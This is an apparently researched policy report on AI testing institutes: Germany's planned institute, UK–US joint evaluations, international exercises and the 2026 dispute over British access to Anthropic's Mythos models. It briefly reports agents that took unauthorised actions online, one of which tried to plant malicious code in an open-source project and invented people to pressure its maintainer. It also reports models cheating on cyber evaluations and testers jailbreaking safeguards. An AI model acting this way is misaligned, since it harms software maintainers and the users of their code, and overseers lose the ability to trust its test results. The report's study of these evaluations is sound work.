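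Wählisch describes two views of the institute's purpose. Bitkom wants a specialised laboratory that studies the threats that frontier models pose to national security and Germany's technological independence. Researchers at DFKI, the German research centre for AI, want it to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind an early plan for the institute, says Germany should not "simply build another centre", according to CERTAIN.

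The narrower plan is the better place for Germany to start, although the broader one covers problems that probably affect more Germans today. Germany is starting with a handful of borrowed officials, and even AISI, with about 200 people, narrowed its work. Other German bodies already deal with data protection and consumer rights, but hardly anyone in the German government can test a frontier model.

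Even an institute with a narrow remit has to decide which models to cover. Pralle and colleagues argue that it should look beyond the general-purpose models covered by the strictest part of the EU AI Act. They mention models trained on genetic sequences, which are not general-purpose but could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that too broad a definition would stretch the institute's staff.

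The institute's two parent agencies create a harder problem. The government says that the institute will not be a regulator, but both agencies are regulators. The Federal Network Agency has a central role in enforcing the EU AI Act in Germany, and BSI has enforcement powers in information security. If a developer told the institute in confidence about a weakness in its new model, the Federal Network Agency could use this information to ask the European Commission to take action against the developer. Developers may therefore decide not to share such information with the institute at all.

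Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and withhold anything the agencies could use against a particular developer. This would reassure companies, but it is awkward while the agencies' own staff do the institute's work, because they can't forget what they learned when they return to their agencies. Having separate staff would solve this problem better than a promise, which is another reason to move on from the first phase fairly soon.

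It also leaves open what happens when the testers find something serious. Wählisch wants Germany to settle in advance who can demand a correction, when the institute must tell the regulators and when it must tell the public. He is right that findings without any consequences would be of little use, but companies will be less willing to cooperate the more surely a finding leads to enforcement. A reasonable compromise would be to keep ordinary test results confidential and require the institute to report only grave dangers on a short list, which companies would see before handing over a model.

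At least one developer, OpenAI, has supported the plan. It registered in August as lobbying for a German institute and offered its experience from other countries, according to Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. This support may help the institute get access to models, although OpenAI does not promise Germany any unreleased ones in the entry. It also fits OpenAI's interests, because a body that advises is less of a burden on developers than one that issues fines.

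### What a small institute can do alone

Germany's BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos, the model that started the debate, but had not yet tested it, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a late October report on the government's answers to parliament. The other small institutes have even less than BSI to offer a developer in return for early access, but they can still do several useful things without anyone's permission.

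The first is to test open models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Testers can remove the safeguards, take as long as they like and keep their questions secret. The results matter because criminals can download the same models, and nobody can withdraw a model once others have copies. The best open models usually trail the best closed ones, so these tests won't show the most that AI can do, but they give some idea of what will soon be available to everyone.

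This work still needs secure computers and close supervision. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Wählisch describes. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Since this happened at the best-funded institute, a new one with borrowed staff should probably begin with tests that are not connected to the internet. A budget based only on researchers' salaries would also leave out the cost of monitoring.

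A small institute can also test models in its own country's languages. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean, or write a clumsy fraudulent letter in one language and a convincing one in another. Developers have the most reason to test the languages that most of their customers use, so Japan and South Korea can add useful tests in theirs. Australia gains little from this because it is mainly English-speaking. Developers probably test fairly well in German, which is widely spoken, so there may be little left for Germany to add.

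Language tests don't require early access. The institute can pay for an ordinary account with a closed model after its release and test the public version. This is a good way to find out whether the safeguards work in Japanese, but a bad way to measure a model's most dangerous abilities, because the safeguards stay on and the developer can record the questions. Most of the cost is paying native speakers with the right expertise, who are needed because a translated marking scheme may miss what makes an answer useful to a criminal in that country.

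An institute can also specialise in its own country's computer systems. Foreign testers can say that a model is good at finding flaws in software, but they don't know which old programs a German bank or a Canadian hospital still runs. The local institute can build a copy of such a system and use it to test the models it has access to. Such a test would come close to addressing what worried Germans about Mythos, and a foreign institute would have trouble running it.

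Finally, a small institute can critically assess other institutes' results. If a foreign institute reports that a model failed at a difficult cyber-attack, the model may be incapable of it, or the testers may have had only three days and poor tools. A competent reader would ask which version the testers had, whether its safeguards were off, how long they spent on elicitation and which people or earlier models they compared it with. A few experienced people could do this for a whole government.

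But they would need to have run tests themselves, so work on open models is useful beyond its direct results. A team that has spent months getting a downloaded model to complete an exercise knows how much better tools can change the score. It can also run another institute's published tasks on the same open model and compare the scores. If they differ widely, one institute has made a mistake or the two have used different methods, and it is useful to know that before a minister relies on the result. Germany could start this with its current staff if other institutes let it see their reports.

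## Joint tests between institutes: what was shared and what was found

The closest cooperation between two institutes began on April 2, 2024, when Britain and the United States signed an agreement. According to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the British and American institutes promised to test advanced models jointly, share research findings and access to models, and let experts move between them.

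AISI shared test results within about three months. Before Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, AISI tested a near-final version and gave its results to the American institute, now CAISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in its document on the model. The post suggests that AISI probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned deeper access. If so, CAISI received the results of a fairly weak test. By early September, CAISI had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and planned to work with AISI on feedback to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

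It is less clear what came of the promise about staff exchanges. When AISI announced its San Francisco office in May 2024, it gave close collaboration with the American institute as one reason. An office in the same country makes contact easier, but it isn't a staff exchange.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show in unusual detail what happens when two governments test the same model.

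Each institute ran its own tests on its own tasks, and the teams helped each other with methods and interpretation. The institutes called the tests joint, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the Sonnet tests "parallel", which is more accurate. Both institutes gave their findings to the developer before release.

To test cyber skills, CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from professional-level competitions. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. Its experts graded each challenge by the skill it required. An "apprentice" task, for example, called for one to three years of professional experience. Both institutes gave the model ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

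The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" is the highest score among the older models the institute tested for comparison.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
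| Apprentice-level cyber challenges | AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Only CAISI published biology results. It asked Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of them. AISI said it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time". Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards and got past them. CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), while AISI also used some of its own.

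The two institutes' results for o1 on cyber tasks seem to contradict each other. In CAISI's test, o1 solved every challenge that any older model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. In AISI's test, o1 did worse than the upgraded Sonnet. The institutes used different tasks, which may explain this, since a model that is especially good at cryptography would do better on a set with many cryptography challenges. The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using software tools, and both teams had to adapt their testing software to help it recover from errors.

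But chance could explain the contradiction. The full o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, gives a standard error of 8 percentage points for o1's 45%. The UK's AISI had 13 apprentice-level challenges, so by the same formula its standard error would be about 14 points. Neither institute's 10-point gap is therefore strong evidence about which model was better at hacking. AISI described o1's cyber results as within the margin of error of the best older models.

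The report also gives two different scores for o1 on AISI's apprentice-level tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's web page gives 36%. The upgraded Sonnet's score on these tasks rose from 36% in the November report to 46% in the December one, although the model was the same. AISI had 14 such tasks in November and 13 in December. One more success and one fewer task would explain the whole rise, since 5 out of 14 is 36% and 6 out of 13 is 46%.

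### Safeguards in 2025 and a Chinese model in 2026

UK AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes no further joint report with CAISI on an unreleased model. In 2025 the two institutes' published work with OpenAI and Anthropic was mostly about safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, each institute tested several versions of the company's classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to misuse a model. The tests took place before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so the company could still fix the problems the institutes found. OpenAI says the institutes tested its safeguards against biological misuse and looked for security flaws in its products.

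These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. They still suggest that safeguards are a good subject for cooperation, because two teams will probably find more weaknesses than one team would. The teams' results don't have to be comparable, since a weakness is real even if only one team finds it.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published one set of results under both names. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment came out a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot's planned deadline for letting anyone download the model.

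One of the tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model at hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where a model can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the leading American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, but the simulated network had no defenders. The institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

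The assessment appeared on July 23, about a month after officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, so the halt had at least one exception. An unflattering report on a Chinese model, written with an ally, may have been easier to approve than one on an American model, though this is a guess.

### The Network and its three exercises

The wider International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

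Shortly before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they used three public tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD2.0 (answering questions from a supplied text) and MMMLU (general knowledge in 14 languages). They knew that the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but their aim was to learn how to run a test together. Their experts met weekly, and each team recorded its choices. One lesson, reported in TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, was that minor differences in method can affect the results.

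Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the Network except the United States as a participant.

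The largest exercise followed in July 2025 and tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Hindi, Korean and Kiswahili. France and Kenya contributed new tasks, and six countries translated material and checked the results in their own languages. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

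The agents did badly, behaving safely in about 40% of cases in English. That was slightly better than in other languages overall, though not for every model or type of risk. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, the best rates reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much harder it is to make an agent safe.

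The two judges also performed poorly. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on such a judge would therefore tend to report that agents were safer than they are. AISI could not easily have caught these mistakes without the other countries' native speakers.

Britain led the part on cyber-attacks. AISI, the EU AI Office and the Australian institute tested two open models on two public sets of challenges. They started from the same settings, and then each institute changed different ones to see the effect. Other members helped read the records of what the agents did.

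The United States is again not among the nine participants AISI lists. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries but doesn't name them. Even if the United States did not take part, it stayed in the Network and later helped with its work on methods. AISI's list of publications, which runs to late October 2026, includes no fourth exercise.

### Why the setup changes the score

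The exercises of 2024 and 2025 produced few findings about particular models, and the institutes didn't name the models in the exercise on agents. The most useful finding, which AISI repeated in 2025, was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

For example, the reported success rate depends on how successes are counted. In the same runs on CAISI's 40 cyber challenges, o1 succeeded in 34.5% of all attempts but solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 65% when p is 10%. The ten-attempt figure is the better guide if an attacker can keep trying without penalty, and the single-attempt figure if one failure would set off an alarm.

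Tools can make an even bigger difference. The full Sonnet report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences. The model did significantly worse than human experts without software for analysing sequences, and slightly better than them with it. A health minister who saw only one of these results could misjudge what the model can do.

In the cyber part of the July 2025 exercise, the institutes varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. One model got worse as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed, so a single standard setting would have put one of them at a disadvantage. The institutes also found technical faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

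Other settings become more important as models improve, because a limit that is high enough for one generation of models can hide what the next one can do. In 2025 the institutes doubled the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent solved almost no additional tasks. By the summer of 2026, AISI was reporting that higher computing limits changed how capable agents appeared, and even how fast AI seemed to be progressing.

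These problems matter more to a government that receives a result than to the institute that produced it. AISI knows how it set up a test and can run it again, but a ministry in another country may see only a percentage with a margin of error, and that margin usually doesn't reflect most of these problems. The o1 report warns that its error bars do not show how much the results might change with a differently designed agent.

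If a country warned its banks about any model that could solve 40% of CAISI's cyber challenges, whether o1 triggered a warning would depend on how CAISI counted the model's attempts. A foreign government would do better to ask what a model did, and with how much help, than to set a threshold for a score from another country's test.

High scores are usually more informative than low ones, because a low score may only reflect weak testing. But a model can get a high score by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the records before trusting a success.

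### Shared software

Using the same software removes some of these differences. AISI released Inspect, its free testing software, in April 2024. CAISI adapted Cybench and its machine-learning tasks to Inspect for the joint tests later that year, so the two institutes used the same software even though their tasks differed. AISI has since added tools for isolating agents from other computers and for searching long records of the agents' actions. In the July 2025 exercise, institutes also used HiBayES, AISI's statistical method for estimating how uncertain a result is. Singapore has its own testing software, Moonshot.

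Institutes that share a program can rerun each other's tests without rewriting them and can read each other's records. They still have to choose the same prompts, tools and limits. There is also a small risk that many institutes using one program will all repeat the same error and take their agreement as confirmation.

### A new name and the guidance of July 2026

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. The new name describes the joint exercises better than the old one, since the exercises had mostly been about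 how to measure.

In February 2026 the Network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. According to UK AISI, the open questions included how much evaluators should disclose and how strict a standard report form should be. Members would have to settle both before one country could easily use another's reports.

In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work and that Britain would publish in July its best practice on evaluating models, Sandle reported for Reuters. AISI announced the guidance on July 23, after the Network had met in Seoul. The whole Network published it as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), under the abbreviation of its new name, NAAIMES.

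Much of the Network's advice is about comparing results. It advises evaluators to score all models' answers by the same rules. Whether every model should get the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor measure of what that model can do. The Network also advises evaluators to keep complete records and note the model's version, who hosted it, whether its safeguards were on, and the exact settings. The host matters because the same model can be more or less capable depending on how a company runs it. If an AI model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its scores.

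The document also recommends using separate tasks for tuning a test and for the final score, as AISI already did in 2024. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the score. With a set as small as Cybench, that would leave 8 to 12 challenges for the score, and each one solved would raise the score by 8 to 13 percentage points. The Network says in a footnote that these shares are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more.

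The guidance is sensible, but it covers the easiest part of the work. It applies to existing automated tests and leaves out AI agents, red teaming, human uplift studies and how to interpret results. The omitted tests reveal the most about dangerous abilities, and a minister needs interpretation most. The Kimi K3 results that AISI and CAISI published on the same day came largely from tests of agents. The Network says many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and it plans to work on agents next. The guidance is also voluntary, and falls far short of the formal acceptance of each other's results that mutual recognition would require.

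### Sharing methods, results and access

| Joint work | Methods | Results | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and o1 tests, 2024 | Discussed by both teams | Published, except AISI's on biology | Each institute had its own |
| Network exercises, 2024–25 | Shared in detail | Published, with some models anonymous | No sign of any |
| Kimi K3 assessment, 2026 | Used jointly | Published as one assessment | Not needed after release |

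Institutes share methods most easily, because a method reveals little about any company's product and helps everyone who uses it. But if an institute publishes its private test tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the tasks would then no longer be a fair test.

Sharing results is harder when they are dangerous. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That is a good rule for public reports, but a foreign government that wants to protect its own hospitals or power stations may need the withheld details. UK AISI could share them privately, as it did with its Sonnet results in June 2024, but only if its agreements with the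 developer allowed it.

The promise to share access has produced the least. Both institutes got access to Sonnet and o1 from the developers for their joint tests, and neither seems to have shared its access with anyone else. Sharing it without permission would be risky, because the developer could withdraw access from both institutes. The other members of the Network practised on models that were apparently already public, so they learned how to test but got no earlier warning of what the next model could do.

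## Who could test American models in 2026: Claude Mythos and the dispute over British access

### April: AISI tests Mythos Preview

AISI got an early warning in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company kept the model from the public because it feared attackers could use it to find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. According to the New York Times article in The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The testing may have taken longer than six days, since the British government told Parliament in May that AISI had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before deployment, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief.

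Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent, but even one success would have been a first. The simulated company was small and weakly defended, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the result was weaker evidence about well-protected targets.

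British ministers acted on it quickly. In their April 15 *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), they cited AISI's tests to warn business leaders that new models were becoming capable of hacking that used to require rare expertise. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, also published joint guidance on preparing for such models. In June a minister told the House of Lords that many basic precautions would make the new models less effective, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

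Other governments got AISI's published findings quickly and for free, but the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. A foreign ministry could read that Mythos had completed the attack without learning what its country's banks should fix first.

Several governments wanted to do their own testing. After months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing a later version, Mythos 5, on September 10, about five months after AISI's report. Germany decided in June to build its own institute. AISI's report evidently did not satisfy these governments, and it may have made them want access more by making the danger more concrete.

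### June: the export restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 around June 10. They share the same underlying technology. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards against its use for cyber-attacks and for biological and chemical research. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's closed cybersecurity programme, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. AISI had tested both models before their release.

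Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. A member of the House of Lords said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes.

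Nobody seems to have said publicly whether the directive applied to AISI, but its wording left little room for an exception. It applied by nationality rather than location, so AISI's British staff could not have avoided it by testing from an office in San Francisco. If Anthropic had to lock out its own foreign engineers, a foreign government's testers were unlikely to be exempt. Techzine describes the order as a ban on distribution to foreign users without a licence, so AISI could in principle have sought one, but there is no sign that it did. Four days later, the minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States, and mentioned no exemption for AISI.

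AISI therefore probably lost access along with everyone else, after finishing its pre-launch tests. The immediate harm was small, because nobody outside could use the models either. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Project Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview, but it is unclear whether AISI did. AISI later published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, so it either had enough material from before June 12 or regained access to the model.

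The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood, from verbal evidence only, that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic had an interest in making these arguments, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

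AISI's tests had already found ways around the safeguards. In the Lords, one member said that these included ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not answer that charge. Anthropic said no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", which would bypass the safeguards very broadly, but AISI could still have found narrower ones. AISI's findings did not prevent the release, and Anthropic says a different report led to the directive.

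CAISI's tests had no more influence than AISI's. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

Foreign governments complained that the restriction punished America's allies. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting, says the European Commission warned that measures should not discriminate against partners. It also says that by August the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent review of the risks of losing access to the newest models. British officials were therefore worried about losing access before AISI missed its first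 Anthropic model.

### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

That model was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1. In its announcement, Anthropic limited access to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

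AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later addressed this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) had already complained to de Zoete on September 7 that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The complaint was about the committee's inquiry into AI and business and did not mention Mythos.

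In his letter, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He gave no reason for the exclusion. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* also quotes him as saying that AISI spoke to its industry partners every day, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test major developers' models. In April, AISI had been the exception among foreign governments, but Anthropic was now treating it like the others.

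Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but they had no confirmation at that point, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic's announcement does suggest that it was not the only one deciding when foreigners could have the model.

On September 9, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally" and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The Astra test showed that another leading American company was still cooperating, but the claim about funding and resources did not explain why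 AISI lacked Mythos 5.1.

The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said Britain needed access to models from around the world, including China, to protect itself and regulate properly, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not reply to either outlet and that neither company commented. There is therefore good evidence of the request, but nobody on either side appears to have confirmed it under their own name.

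The American reasons also come from an unnamed official, who told Politico that the White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them, and every additional organisation that holds the model could leak it. But AISI had handled unreleased American models for more than two years, and excluding it also meant losing its testers' help in finding weaknesses.

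The same official said that the developers were "American companies" and that a US review first was "our policy with every new frontier model". The first statement is about the United States deciding who sees American technology, which has nothing to do with safety. The second is hard to reconcile with AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, unless American agencies had finished reviewing that model first. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports a more political motive. According to the paper, Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

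After the first report about Mythos 5.1, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that it was "just the start of what is to come" and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on American models may look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. This view is a good explanation of the official's remark about American companies but a weaker explanation of what happened next.

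### October: access returns

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, leaving developers free to give AISI early access again. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, also drawing on the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Washington's reasons are otherwise unclear.

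Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so it measures how long the public knew about the request. The interruption itself may have been longer. If the same restriction already applied to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it, AISI had been without access to that model for at least 40 days by October 11.

On October 12, Narayan confirmed on the record that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was good evidence that AISI still had access to some new American models, but weaker evidence that the dispute was over, because Politico's report had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, and Narayan did not list the other models. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so he could not easily announce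 that AISI had regained it all.

He also said, according to The Indian Express, that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Still, the government's talks with the United States made him "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

AISI's later publications partly support him. On December 1 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. This network had stronger security than the one in the April test and no planted way in. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards off, which takes considerable cooperation from the developer. AISI wrote that it expected to test other companies' models in the future, so this report does not show whether Anthropic had resumed full access.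 By then there was still no public sign that AISI had tested Mythos 5.1.

| Event | On the record | Known only from the press |
|---|---|---|
| April: Mythos Preview | AISI tested it and published results | No other foreign government had access |
| June: export restriction | The order covered all foreign nationals; both models went offline | Which officials pressed to reopen access |
| September 1: Mythos 5.1 | No organisation outside the United States had it, according to Anthropic | British suspicions of an American request |
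| September 24: White House request | No named official confirmed it | The request, where it came from and the reasons |
| October 11: reversal | AISI was testing new models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Washington withdrew the request after Narayan's lobbying |

### Who has to agree before a country can rely on AISI

The developer has to agree first, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It may refuse for commercial reasons or because it considers another tester too risky. In October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told Byrne's committee that the companies would act on convincing evidence from AISI or the British intelligence services that a model was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's representative mentioned pausing deployment or training, and Anthropic's said the company would withdraw the model.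 Both added that they cannot always switch off a model that another company hosts. The promise is voluntary, and AISI can hardly provide such evidence about a model it hasn't tested.

Next, the American government has to allow the developer to share. In June it used a legal order, which Anthropic obeyed although it disagreed. In September it apparently only asked. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along, and Kommersant, citing Politico, wrote that the companies raised no objection. Anthropic had lost its two best models for weeks in the summer, so it could easily foresee what might follow a refusal. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a bad time to fight the government. An informal request can therefore work almost as well as an export ban, and it is much easier to make, change or deny.

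AISI then decides what to tell other countries. Its agreements with developers limit what it can pass on, and it may have to withhold results that would help attackers. Burnham's government has been generous in offering expertise, which is the part of this cooperation that Britain controls. In November, Britain and Norway said they would explore closer cooperation between AISI and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* mentions sharing good practice in testing and exchanging knowledge of what advanced models can do. It contains no promise about access to models or particular test results, and Britain could not have made a reliable one.

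Countries that rely on AISI's tests have less influence over its access to American models than Britain does. When Washington blocked that access in September, Narayan could lobby for AISI, but a Norwegian minister who relied on its tests would have had to hope that he succeeded. Norway could ask Anthropic or the White House for access directly, but then it would be doing the hard part of the work that it had hoped to leave to Britain.

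A foreign government waiting for AISI's findings might not know that AISI had been unable to test a model. The Financial Times reported AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 about a week after the model's release, and British ministers were reluctant to discuss it. A government could have taken the silence to mean that the tests were still running or had found nothing worrying. AISI could easily fix this by telling its partners which important models it has not been able to test. Developers might dislike a public list, but a private one would reveal very little.

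Waiting for permission also delays AISI's results. If American agencies used all 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and AISI then needed at least five weeks for its full sequence of tests, the results would arrive at least 65 days after the American government first got the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 21 days after Mythos 5.1. A country that relied on AISI could receive its full report after the company had already replaced the model.

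Delays of this length can matter. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Nobody has shown that an earlier AISI report would have prevented this. But defenders in such a case need to know within days what a new model can do, as British businesses did in April.

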